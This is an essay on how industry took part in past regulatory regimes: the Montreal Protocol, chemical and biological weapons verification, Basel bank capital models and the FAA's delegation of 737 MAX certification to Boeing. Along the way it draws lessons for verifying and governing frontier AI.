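The Montreal Protocol dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals that cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile argued for delay. According to Smith (1998), it led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986.

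*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's shift to lobbying for a binding treaty largely to the company's commercial position. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, while European governments had not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. They had too many factories for the remaining demand and could not raise prices for over a decade. DuPont had identified several substitutes in the 1970s, but these were either too toxic or too expensive, and no customer would pay more while CFCs were legal. The company gave up the research around 1980.

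In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont's scientists modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Company officials also concluded that strict American rules were coming. Those rules would not bind DuPont's European rivals, but a treaty would.

A treaty could also make the substitutes profitable. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and few other companies had the engineering skill or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. Buyers could afford the higher price because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough.

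DuPont still wanted a slow transition, over 20 to 30 years rather than the ten the EPA wanted. It accepted the protocol's original 50% cut for developed countries partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Three senators had recently written to remind the company of its old pledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

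DuPont said it had followed the science. Glas makes this case for the company in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, and an executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that management had already settled on substitutes in 1986. Scientific and commercial motives are also hard to separate, because each new finding made strict regulation more likely. But profit better explains why DuPont wanted a treaty that would bind its competitors, instead of just leaving the business quietly.

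Writers disagree about how ready the substitutes were. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects the common belief that substitutes were readily available when the negotiations began. These accounts can both be right, since a company can patent a process before it is ready to produce the chemical commercially. DuPont (1986) complained that it had no market or regulatory incentive to commercialise the alternatives. Once the protocol created that incentive, products began to appear within about two years.

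DuPont's early support brought it influence. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) credits DuPont and its British rival ICI with an important part in shaping governments' negotiating positions. But DuPont did not control what followed. Electronics companies did not need its replacement because they learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or not to clean them at all. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes that also did some damage to ozone. HFC-134a turned out to be a strong greenhouse gas, and governments had to address it in a later amendment.

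### Company engineers on the panels

Governments needed to know which uses of CFCs had workable alternatives, and the people who knew best worked for the companies that made or used the chemicals. In 1989 the protocol's members approved four panels of experts, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and later merged the last two. Engineers from industry sat on the technology panel with officials and academics. Governments decided what to require after the panels had assessed what was feasible.

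This arrangement spread knowledge in both directions. DeSombre gives the example of oil and gas company representatives who served on panels about halons, the ozone-depleting gases used in fire extinguishers. They then changed how their own companies fought fires, and the rest of the industry followed. DuPont told a congressional committee in 2007 that one of its atmospheric scientists had spent two years on loan to the UN Environment Programme.

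A company's engineer might declare a safer alternative impossible because his employer sells the old product. Engineers from companies that sold or wanted the alternative could contradict him, which was easier here than in an industry whose firms all want the same thing. Governments also scrutinized requests to exempt "essential" uses and rejected a number of them. Members of the technology panel must now disclose their interests every year. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP members*, one co-chair declares that she often consults for the agencies that carry out the protocol's projects.

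The panels had more influence because the protocol made their advice easy to act on. A two-thirds majority could tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the list, and the change bound every member six months later. Members used this rule to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. A treaty limiting frontier AI would probably fall behind the technology if every revision required ratification.

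### Trade limits and the Multilateral Fund

A country outside the protocol could have kept making cheap CFCs and taken over the business that members gave up. The protocol's trade rules removed most of that opportunity. Members could not import the main CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export those CFCs to non-members from 1993, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Members later stopped buying non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs.

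The accounting rules pushed in the same direction. The protocol limits both what a country produces and what it consumes, where

consumption = production + imports − exports

If a country made 100 tonnes and exported 40, its consumption was counted as 60 tonnes. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so if all 40 tonnes went to a non-member, the exporting country's consumption was counted as 100 tonnes. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join.

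Governments considered banning trade in goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards. They dropped the idea after the technology panel reported in 1993 that traces of CFCs would often be undetectable or very expensive to find.

Developing countries had caused little of the damage and had more urgent uses for their money, so they received an extra ten years to comply, and from 1991 the Multilateral Fund paid their additional costs of switching to other chemicals. Richer countries agreed on $240m for the first three years, including $80m to cover the entry of India and China, and just over $1bn for the following six. Developed and developing countries each held seven of the 14 seats on the committee that approved the spending. At its third meeting, the committee sent back all the work programmes that the UN agencies and the World Bank had proposed.

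The Montreal Protocol had 163 members by 1997 and, according to the WTO, reached universal ratification in 2009. The OECD cautions that trade limits, funding and longer deadlines all encouraged countries to join, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The sum set aside for India and China suggests that trade limits alone would not have been enough.

### Near-zero production, and some cheating

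World production of CFCs fell from about a million tonnes a year when governments signed the protocol to almost zero by 2010. The UN Environment Programme puts the overall reduction in ozone-depleting substances at about 98% since 1990. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition around 2040.

The treaty set the limits, but much of the reduction came from national measures. DeSombre describes an American tax that rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995 for the standard CFC. By the mid-1990s, the tax had tripled the price of many of the substances it covered. The higher prices made substitutes competitive, but they also made smuggling profitable. A garage could earn up to $2,000 on a canister of illegal refrigerant for car air conditioners, and by one industry estimate, up to 20% of the CFCs in use came from the black market. In the compliance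 condition, the tax increased g, the gain from cheating, and customs officers could not easily tell a new CFC from a legal recycled one.

A more serious breach emerged in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years. Later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. According to the campaign group EIA (2025), the members' own reviews then found weaknesses in how the protocol detects illegal production and trade. The protocol relies on governments to report their own figures and has no inspectors, but anyone with the right instruments can measure the air. No comparable measurement would reveal that an AI company had secretly trained a dangerous model.

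### How companies helped design the weapons inspections

Some industrial chemicals can also be used as weapons. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use large amounts of it to make plastics. A ban on chemical weapons therefore needed inspections of ordinary factories, whose owners worried about their trade secrets.

Chemical companies also had reasons to help. In the 1980s Iraq had used poison gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, with chemicals and equipment bought partly from Western companies. In January 1989 the press revealed that a German firm, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. That September Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for governments and companies, and more than 60 countries took part. The industry's representatives declared their support for a complete ban and offered to help make it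 work. The CMA was among the supporters, a month before it introduced Responsible Care without any inspectors. Weapons inspections threatened its members' profits much less than inspections under Responsible Care would have, because hardly any of them wanted to make chemical weapons.

Industry experts then advised the negotiators in Geneva on how factories kept records and what an inspector could reasonably ask for. Governments also organised trial inspections at working plants, including an Akzo plant in West Virginia in 1989. Negotiators learned from these trials how long a visit took, which documents were useful and what a company needed to keep confidential. Britain ran practice inspections at military sites and concluded that hosts could admit inspectors even to highly secret buildings if they controlled what the inspectors saw.

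The convention came into force in 1997. In the United States, the CMA pressed the Senate to ratify it, warning that staying out could cost American companies up to $600m a year in exports. Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention restricts trade with non-members, so the industry had a financial stake in ratification.

### Schedules, declarations and visits

The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists, called schedules. The schedules determine how closely inspectors watch a factory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the factories. Since the mid-2010s it has planned 241 industry inspections in a normal year, although the pandemic reduced the number in 2020 and 2021.

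| Group | Examples | Annual amount that triggers a declaration | Planned inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | More than 100 grams, for research, medicine or protection only | 11 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 42 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 19 |
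| Other organic chemicals | Many unlisted products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 169 |

A company whose factory makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, for example, declares the amount to a national authority, which passes it on to the OPCW. Because the factory makes more than ten tonnes, inspectors may visit. They give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to four days. They compare the declaration with production and sales records, walk through the plant and may take samples. They check whether the amounts add up, whether any of the chemical has gone missing and whether the plant is making anything from Schedule 1. A factory making a Schedule 3 chemical gets five days' notice and a visit of about a day.

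Managed access lets the hosts protect secrets during these visits. They can put away papers, cover control panels, log off computers and have inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. Inspectors can also set their equipment to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that it does not reveal, for example, the recipe for a new pesticide. If the hosts keep something hidden, they must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not a weapon. A similar test for AI could show whether a model crosses an agreed limit without giving inspectors the model.

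More than 4,000 plants fall into the last group in the table, so at 169 visits a year inspectors would reach the average plant about once every 25 years. The threat of discovery therefore depends heavily on declarations, customs records and intelligence. Infrequent inspection is less of a problem with ordinary companies, which have little to gain from cheating, but a government that wants chemical weapons may see much more to gain.

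### The inspection that nobody requested

Challenge inspections are supposed to deal with such a government. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block a frivolous request by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may still use managed access, and it has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site.

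From 1997 to at least 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, but the OPCW investigated with special fact-finding teams instead. After a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help on British territory and did not request an inspection of Russia. A government that requests a challenge inspection risks revealing its intelligence sources, prompting a counter-demand, and clearing the accused if the team finds nothing. The United States also weakened challenge inspections with its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

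The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred someone, but there is no way to observe that. Routine inspections, which involve no accusation, have at least taken place thousands of times and given companies and inspectors practice.

### The biological protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would add checks. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. It required members to declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants, and it provided for random visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

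On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the draft protocol or any revision of it. His government believed the protocol could not detect violations, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a government making weapons would leave the site off its declaration. It also thought that visits would endanger its biodefence work and companies' confidential information, and that the protocol could weaken controls on exporting sensitive equipment. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year without agreement.

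PhRMA, the main association of American drug companies, had opposed random visits since the 1990s. A company's most valuable possession might be a single strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grew best, and an expert visitor could learn a lot from a glance at the equipment. PhRMA also feared that the public would see a visit from weapons inspectors as an accusation. It would accept investigations only where there was evidence of a breach. Russian officials' visits to Pfizer sites in 1994, under an agreement between Russia, the United States and Britain, had added to the wariness.

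The protocol's supporters, who included the European Union and several American arms-control groups, replied that chemical companies had operated under managed access since 1997 without the losses they had feared. The draft left the hosts to decide what visitors could see on a random visit. Drug factories also regularly admitted health inspectors, who saw much more. The companies could fairly answer that health inspectors work for a regulator with strict confidentiality rules, while an international team might include someone from a competitor's country.

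Supporters said that no one expected detection to be certain. They argued that a cheating government would have to maintain a false declaration for years, and that each contradiction would give investigators a lead. Iraq offers some support for this. UN inspectors discovered that it had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents for an offensive programme. But it did not admit putting them into weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, a senior official, defected. The inspectors also had the Security Council's backing and far wider access than the draft protocol allowed.

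Some supporters also found it odd that the United States called the visits both too weak and too intrusive, especially as American negotiators had helped to weaken them. But both complaints could be true, because a short visit may be long enough for inspectors to notice a trade secret and too short for them to find a hidden weapon. Amy Smithson's *House of Cards* (2001) reports that industry scientists doubted the draft's monitoring methods, and it calls for proper field trials. The chemical negotiators had held such trials from an early stage, whereas the United States did little to test the biological measures.

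The US government had its own secrets to protect and might well have rejected the draft even if PhRMA had approved it, so the drug companies don't deserve most of the blame for the failure. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the government had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and, from commercial parts, a small germ factory, both for defensive research.

### Why chemicals were easier than germs

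The availability of substitutes explains a great deal about ozone but little about the difference between the two weapons treaties. DuPont had to give up one product but could sell another. Chemical companies had almost no commercial use for sarin and could keep making phosgene. The biological protocol would not have required drug companies to stop using microbes or fermenters either.

The ban on chemical weapons was easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons because a militarily useful stock of nerve agent runs to tonnes. Making that much requires purchases and produces waste that an inspector can compare with the records. A vial of bacteria, however, can grow into a dangerous amount within days, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence nearly as quickly. A trained AI model is more like the bacteria than the nerve agent because it is easy to copy.

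Chemical companies could protect their trade secrets from inspectors more easily than biology companies could. An inspector can confirm that a plant makes no sarin without learning how it makes its pesticide. In biology, the organism the inspector needs to examine may itself be the trade secret. AI inspections have a similar problem, because access deep enough to find a dangerous capability may also reveal how the company built the model.

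Chemical companies also had more reason than drug companies to support a treaty. They wanted to overcome their public association with poison gas, and they stood to lose export sales if their country stayed out. Few people associated drug companies with germ warfare, and those companies would not lose a market if the protocol failed. Governments could reserve valuable contracts, or access to advanced chips, for companies and countries that accept inspection of AI. AI companies would then have something to lose by staying outside, as CFC producers did.

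The biological convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022 its members set up a working group to consider, among other things, how to verify compliance.

### Who did the six tasks

| Task | Responsible Care | Montreal Protocol | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | The CMA wrote the practices; each company chose its own targets | Governments, on the panels' advice | Governments, after consulting industry | Governments |
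| Getting access | Nobody at first; hired auditors from 2005 | National authorities | OPCW inspectors, through the host government | National authorities; the 2001 draft would have added international visits |
| Checking claims | Companies graded themselves; auditors later checked management systems | The secretariat reviewed governments' figures; scientists measured the air | OPCW inspectors compared declarations with plants and records | No international body |
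| Reporting incidents | Factories reported toxic releases to the EPA by law | Governments reported production and trade | Companies made declarations to governments, which passed them to the OPCW | Governments exchanged information each year, though many did not take part |
| Stopping dangerous activity | The company, or a public regulator | Governments, through quotas and bans | Governments; the OPCW cannot close a factory | Governments |
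| Penalising breaches | The CMA could expel a member but had not done so | Governments punished companies; other members could suspend a country's treaty rights | Governments punished companies; OPCW members could suspend a country's rights or refer it to the UN | Governments punished offenders; a member could complain to the UN Security Council |

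## Banks and aircraft: regulators who relied on companies' own assessments, 1996 to 2020

A company's staff usually know more than officials do about how many of a bank's borrowers will default, or what a new aircraft will do when a sensor fails. An outsider can't judge these risks as easily as a weapons inspector can compare a factory's records with what is in its tanks. From the 1990s, bank supervisors let large banks calculate part of their own capital requirements. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees approve much of Boeing's design work. In both cases, regulators could refuse permission, but they often had to decide using the company's own figures.

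### Letting banks measure their own risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is made up of central banks and bank regulators. Central bank governors from a group of rich countries set it up in 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks with losses. The Committee has no founding treaty, and its standards have no legal force until its members write them into national rules.

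Its main subject is capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and retained profits. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Committee agreed that an international bank should have capital worth at least 8% of its assets, after weighting each asset for risk. For a group of similar loans, that means

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

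The 1988 rules gave almost every company loan a risk weight of 100%, which meant that a bank needed £8m of capital for every £100m it lent. Lending to a stable multinational therefore took as much capital as lending the same amount to a struggling shop. Banks complained that this rewarded risky lending, since the shop paid more interest. Supervisors accepted much of this argument and doubted that officials could write a table of risk weights detailed enough to fix the problem.

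In 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use their own models for trading risk. A bank estimated the daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, and its capital requirement was based on at least three times the model's estimate for a ten-day period. Supervisors could detect a bad model by counting the days on which losses exceeded its daily estimate. With a correct model, this should happen two or three times in 250 trading days. The multiplier rose if it happened five times or more, and reached four if it happened ten times.

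In 2004 the Committee extended the idea to ordinary lending. If national supervisors approved its model, a large bank could now estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much of the loan it would lose if that happened. The bank then put these estimates into the Committee's formula to calculate the risk weight.

If the model puts the risk weight of the same £100m of loans at 40%, the bank needs only £3.2m of capital. If the loans earn £1m a year after costs, the return is 12.5% on £8m of capital but 31% on £3.2m. The bank therefore gains from an optimistic model even if nobody there intends to cheat. Lowering the second estimate is especially tempting because the risk weight is proportional to it. If the bank halves its estimate of the loss on a default, the capital it needs also halves, to £1.6m.

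Loan models are also harder to check than trading models, because a trading desk produces a result every day, while a large company or a government may go decades without defaulting. Tests of whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe are similarly hard to check, because there are hardly any catastrophes to compare their results with.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, got its supervisor's approval to use its own models in June 2007. In *The run on the Rock* (2008), the House of Commons Treasury Committee recounts that the bank then felt able to raise its interim dividend by about 30%. In September its customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The immediate cause was a lack of short-term funding rather than bad mortgages, so a better model would not have saved the bank, but the approval let it pay out money that it would soon need.

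The American bank JPMorgan used a more clearly misleading model. In January 2012, when its London trading office was over its risk limit, the bank switched to a new model that cut the office's reported risk by about half overnight. The bank's own investigation later found that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers when the designer had meant it to divide by their average. The office went on to lose more than $6bn. A US Senate inquiry found that the bank had told its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, to expect a much lower risk figure, and that the supervisor had not questioned it.

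### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

Banks' average risk weights differed widely, and outsiders could not tell whether some banks held safer loans or just had more generous models. The Basel Committee tried to separate the two explanations by comparing banks' estimates for the same borrowers. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes the exercise, which involved 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions and a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for the borrowers to which it was exposed, so these were the figures it used in its own capital calculations.

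The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were and, above all, how much a bank would lose in a default. For many government borrowers, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Some banks also rated borrowers from their own region as safer.

The Committee then assumed that every bank had reported capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and recalculated the figure using the median bank's risk weights. One bank fell to 7.8% and another rose to 11.8%. Twenty-two of the 32 stayed within one percentage point of 10%. Of the other ten, only two had used unusually low risk weights, and eight had been more cautious than the median. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (January 2013) found a comparable spread in a similar exercise on trading risk with 15 banks.

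These results suggest that banks were not making the numbers up, but also that their models could not be trusted. Across a wider group of banks, up to three quarters of the differences in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned. But a gap of four percentage points between two banks with the same loans is large when the minimum is 8%. The calculation also assumed that banks treated the rest of their lending to governments, banks and companies as they treated the listed borrowers, though the list covered less than a tenth of the average participant's company lending. Visits to 12 of the banks showed that some outliers had adjusted their estimates by judgement because they had so little data. Because the exercise measured only disagreement between banks, it could not detect an error they all shared.

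It was still a clever test, because the supervisors did not need to know the right answer. An AI regulator could ask several companies to assess the same model with their own safety tests. If one company rated the danger far lower than the others did, the regulator would know to check that company's assessment first.

### The output floor

In December 2017 the Committee limited how much a bank could gain from its models. A large bank now has to calculate its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the Committee's standard table. Its total under the models counts only if it is at least 72.5% of the total under the table. This is the output floor:

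required capital = 8% × the larger of (modelled total) and (72.5% × standard total)

For a bank holding only the £100m of loans, the modelled total is £40m and the standard total is £100m. The floor is £72.5m, so the bank needs £5.8m of capital instead of £3.2m. Using the model still lowers the requirement by £2.2m compared with the table, but a lower risk estimate would not reduce it further.

The floor's drawback is that a bank whose loans warrant a 40% risk weight must hold capital as if they warranted 72.5%. The bank could replace some of them with riskier loans without needing more capital, which is the problem that models were meant to solve. Supervisors accepted this because the floor works even when they cannot tell a good model from one that understates risk. A rule for AI could similarly require certain safeguards for every model above a given size, whatever the company's own tests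 showed.

### Where the floor applies now

The floor was due to start in 2022, but the Committee delayed it to 2023 because of the pandemic, with five years to phase it in, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. The Basel Committee says the floor was in effect in around 80% of 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. That figure includes jurisdictions where the floor is still below 72.5%. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that only about a third of members had put all the revised standards fully into effect, and that Turkey and India had fully implemented none.

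The United States has done more than any other country to unsettle the rest. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that the largest US banks already calculate their capital requirements with both their own models and the regulators' standard method, and must meet the stricter result. In 2023 regulators proposed rules that would have raised big banks' requirements by up to 20%. The banks lobbied hard against them, and in March 2026 regulators proposed a replacement that would cut requirements by about 5%, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to finalise the rules that month.

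Two members of the Federal Reserve's board disagree about how far the proposal departs from Basel. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, calls the deviations modest. She points out that the biggest one stops banks from using their own models for lending, which leaves American banks with higher capital requirements than their foreign competitors. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, counts more than 20 material deviations that lower requirements and fears a "race to the bottom". For trading, the proposal drops the floor and makes the standard calculation a ceiling, so a bank's model could lower its requirement but never raise it above the standard figure.

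Both descriptions are accurate, because the proposal would rely on banks' models less for lending and more for trading. Barr has the better case on the overall effect, since total requirements would fall. He also notes that the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by over 30%. Fewer people will therefore check the models that remain.

Other countries have been waiting to see what the United States does. The UK postponed its rules to 1 January 2027 partly for that reason. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025) gives 2030 as the year the UK floor should reach its full level. Canada has stopped at 67.5% (£5.4m in the £100m example) until further notice and promises banks two years' warning before any increase, according to Routledge's *Statement from the Superintendent of Financial Institutions on the Basel III standardized capital floor level*.

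In the European Union, most of the rules took effect in January 2025 with temporary concessions. Some would like to keep these, but Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, reports resistance from Finnish and Dutch supervisors. Of the reform options, making the concessions permanent would cut requirements most by 2033, according to Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*. The Brussels Times' *EU finance ministers eye banking overhaul as €11.2b costs expose inefficiencies* reports that the European Commission has promised not to "lower the bar". EU RegCORE (2026), in *EU’s State Of The Union 2026*, expects banking reform in the first quarter of 2027.

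The Basel Committee cannot compel its members to comply, but it compares each member's rules with the agreed standard and publishes a grade. In December 2025 it found the UK's rules on stable funding "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In 2014 it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the third of four grades, and the EU kept the main concessions that had led to that grade. Assessments of the newest rules are scheduled to run until 2030.

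### What the G20 built after 2008

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008, and governments in North America and Europe soon began rescuing other banks. The leaders of the G20 countries met for the first time that November, in Washington, and agreed on a reform plan. They met again in London in April 2009, where they turned a small forum of finance officials into the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and gave every G20 country a seat. Burnham cites this response as a precedent for AI.

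The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. FSB members agree on common principles, each country puts them into its own law, and national regulators enforce them, with no inspections by the FSB itself. In November 2011, for example, the FSB published a list of 29 too-big-to-fail banks. The Basel Committee worked out how much extra capital each should hold, initially 1% to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and governments made the requirement binding in their own countries.

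Members also agreed to reviews in which officials from other countries examine one member's financial regulation, or one topic across all members, and publish the findings. Supervisors from the countries where each of the largest cross-border banks operates meet in a supervisory college. The bank's home supervisor usually leads, and the others share what they know about its local business. Together they can spot risks that none of them could see alone, but the college makes no binding decisions, and in a crisis each supervisor still has to protect its own country's depositors.

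Published lists of uncooperative countries added some pressure. On the day of the London summit, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay as having made no commitment to share tax information. It removed all four within a week, once they had made the commitment, but the new laws and agreements took much longer. The FSB later ran a similar exercise on cooperation between financial regulators, and in 2011 it named Libya and Venezuela, which had little to lose in international finance, as uncooperative.

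The reforms did change banks. The Basel Committee's members agreed on much stricter capital rules in 2010, and over the following decade the largest international banks roughly doubled their best-quality capital relative to risk-weighted assets. Banks kept lending when the pandemic arrived in 2020, but governments and central banks were supporting borrowers on an enormous scale, which makes the continued lending weaker evidence that the reforms worked.

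Other parts of the plan moved slowly. The G20 wanted standardised derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) to go through central clearing houses by the end of 2012, but most members missed the deadline. Plans for closing a failing global bank without a rescue also proved hard to use. The Swiss authorities had such a plan when Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, but they chose to arrange a takeover by UBS with public guarantees.

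Governments agreed quickly in 2008 because they were already losing money to one another's mistakes. After the US government rescued the insurer AIG, billions of dollars of the rescue money went to French, German and British banks that AIG owed. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, had taken deposits from around 300,000 people in Britain through its online brand, Icesave. European rules made Iceland the main supervisor of that business. When the bank failed, the British government compensated the savers itself and used a law that also covered terrorism to freeze the bank's British assets.

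Every G20 country already licensed banks and employed people with the legal power to examine them, and the Basel Committee had been writing common standards for 20 years. Governments could also tighten the 8% rule without first agreeing on what capital was. Frontier AI has no shared standard that old, and AISI has no regulatory powers. There has also been no shared loss from AI on the scale of 2008, so each government is freer to hope that others will take precautions in its place.

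### Boeing employees working for the regulator

A new type of airliner needs a certificate from the aviation authority of the country where it is designed. In the United States that is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and federal law has long let it delegate part of the certification work to private individuals. For decades the FAA appointed engineers at Boeing who reviewed designs on its behalf and reported to FAA staff. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company ran its own certification unit and chose its members, who still acted for the FAA but now reported to Boeing managers. The unit had roughly 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

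Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, an updated version of a plane that had first flown in 1967. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA was supposed to keep whatever was new or critical to safety and delegate the rest, so the division of work depended on knowing what was new.

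The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose back down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 test pilots found that the plane also handled poorly at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, made it rely on only one kind of sensor and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now activate it, and it could act again each time the pilots corrected it.

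### What the inquiries found

Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA revised certification documents describing the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's documents had never presented MCAS as one complete system, so each reviewer saw only part of it.

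Some Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA knew that MCAS could be dangerous. The US House transport committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS moved the tail unprompted, a result he judged "catastrophic". At least four members of the certification unit learned of this, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Another member asked colleagues in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could make the plane vulnerable, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

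Boeing had a financial interest in what the FAA knew. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m on every plane if MAX pilots needed simulator training, and its managers wanted customers to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX with a short computer course. One of Boeing's senior pilots persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 the company admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5bn, most of it to airlines and the victims' families. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

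On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta repeatedly triggered MCAS until the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail. In December its analysts estimated that without a repair the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

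Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that Boeing had tested this assumption without simulating the failed sensor, which on the real flights set off several other alarms at once. A regulator that had only Boeing's description of the test could not easily have spotted the omission.

Delegation also affected what people were willing to report. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents from the certification unit said they had encountered undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers in a dispute over protecting the rudder cables, the kind of decision people call regulatory capture.

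### How other countries came to rely on the certificate

Few countries had the resources to examine every foreign aircraft from scratch. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country generally accepts the airworthiness certificate of a plane registered in another member country, as long as the other country's rules meet international minimums. Under an agreement that took effect in 2011, the United States and the European Union also accepted most of each other's technical findings on new designs, and each concentrated on features that were new, unusual or covered by different rules. European regulators approved the MAX in March 2017, soon after the FAA.

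This mutual recognition saved much duplicated work. But a European official who accepted an FAA finding about the MAX was often accepting a Boeing employee's finding. The official also relied on the FAA to point out what was new, and the FAA relied on Boeing for that information.

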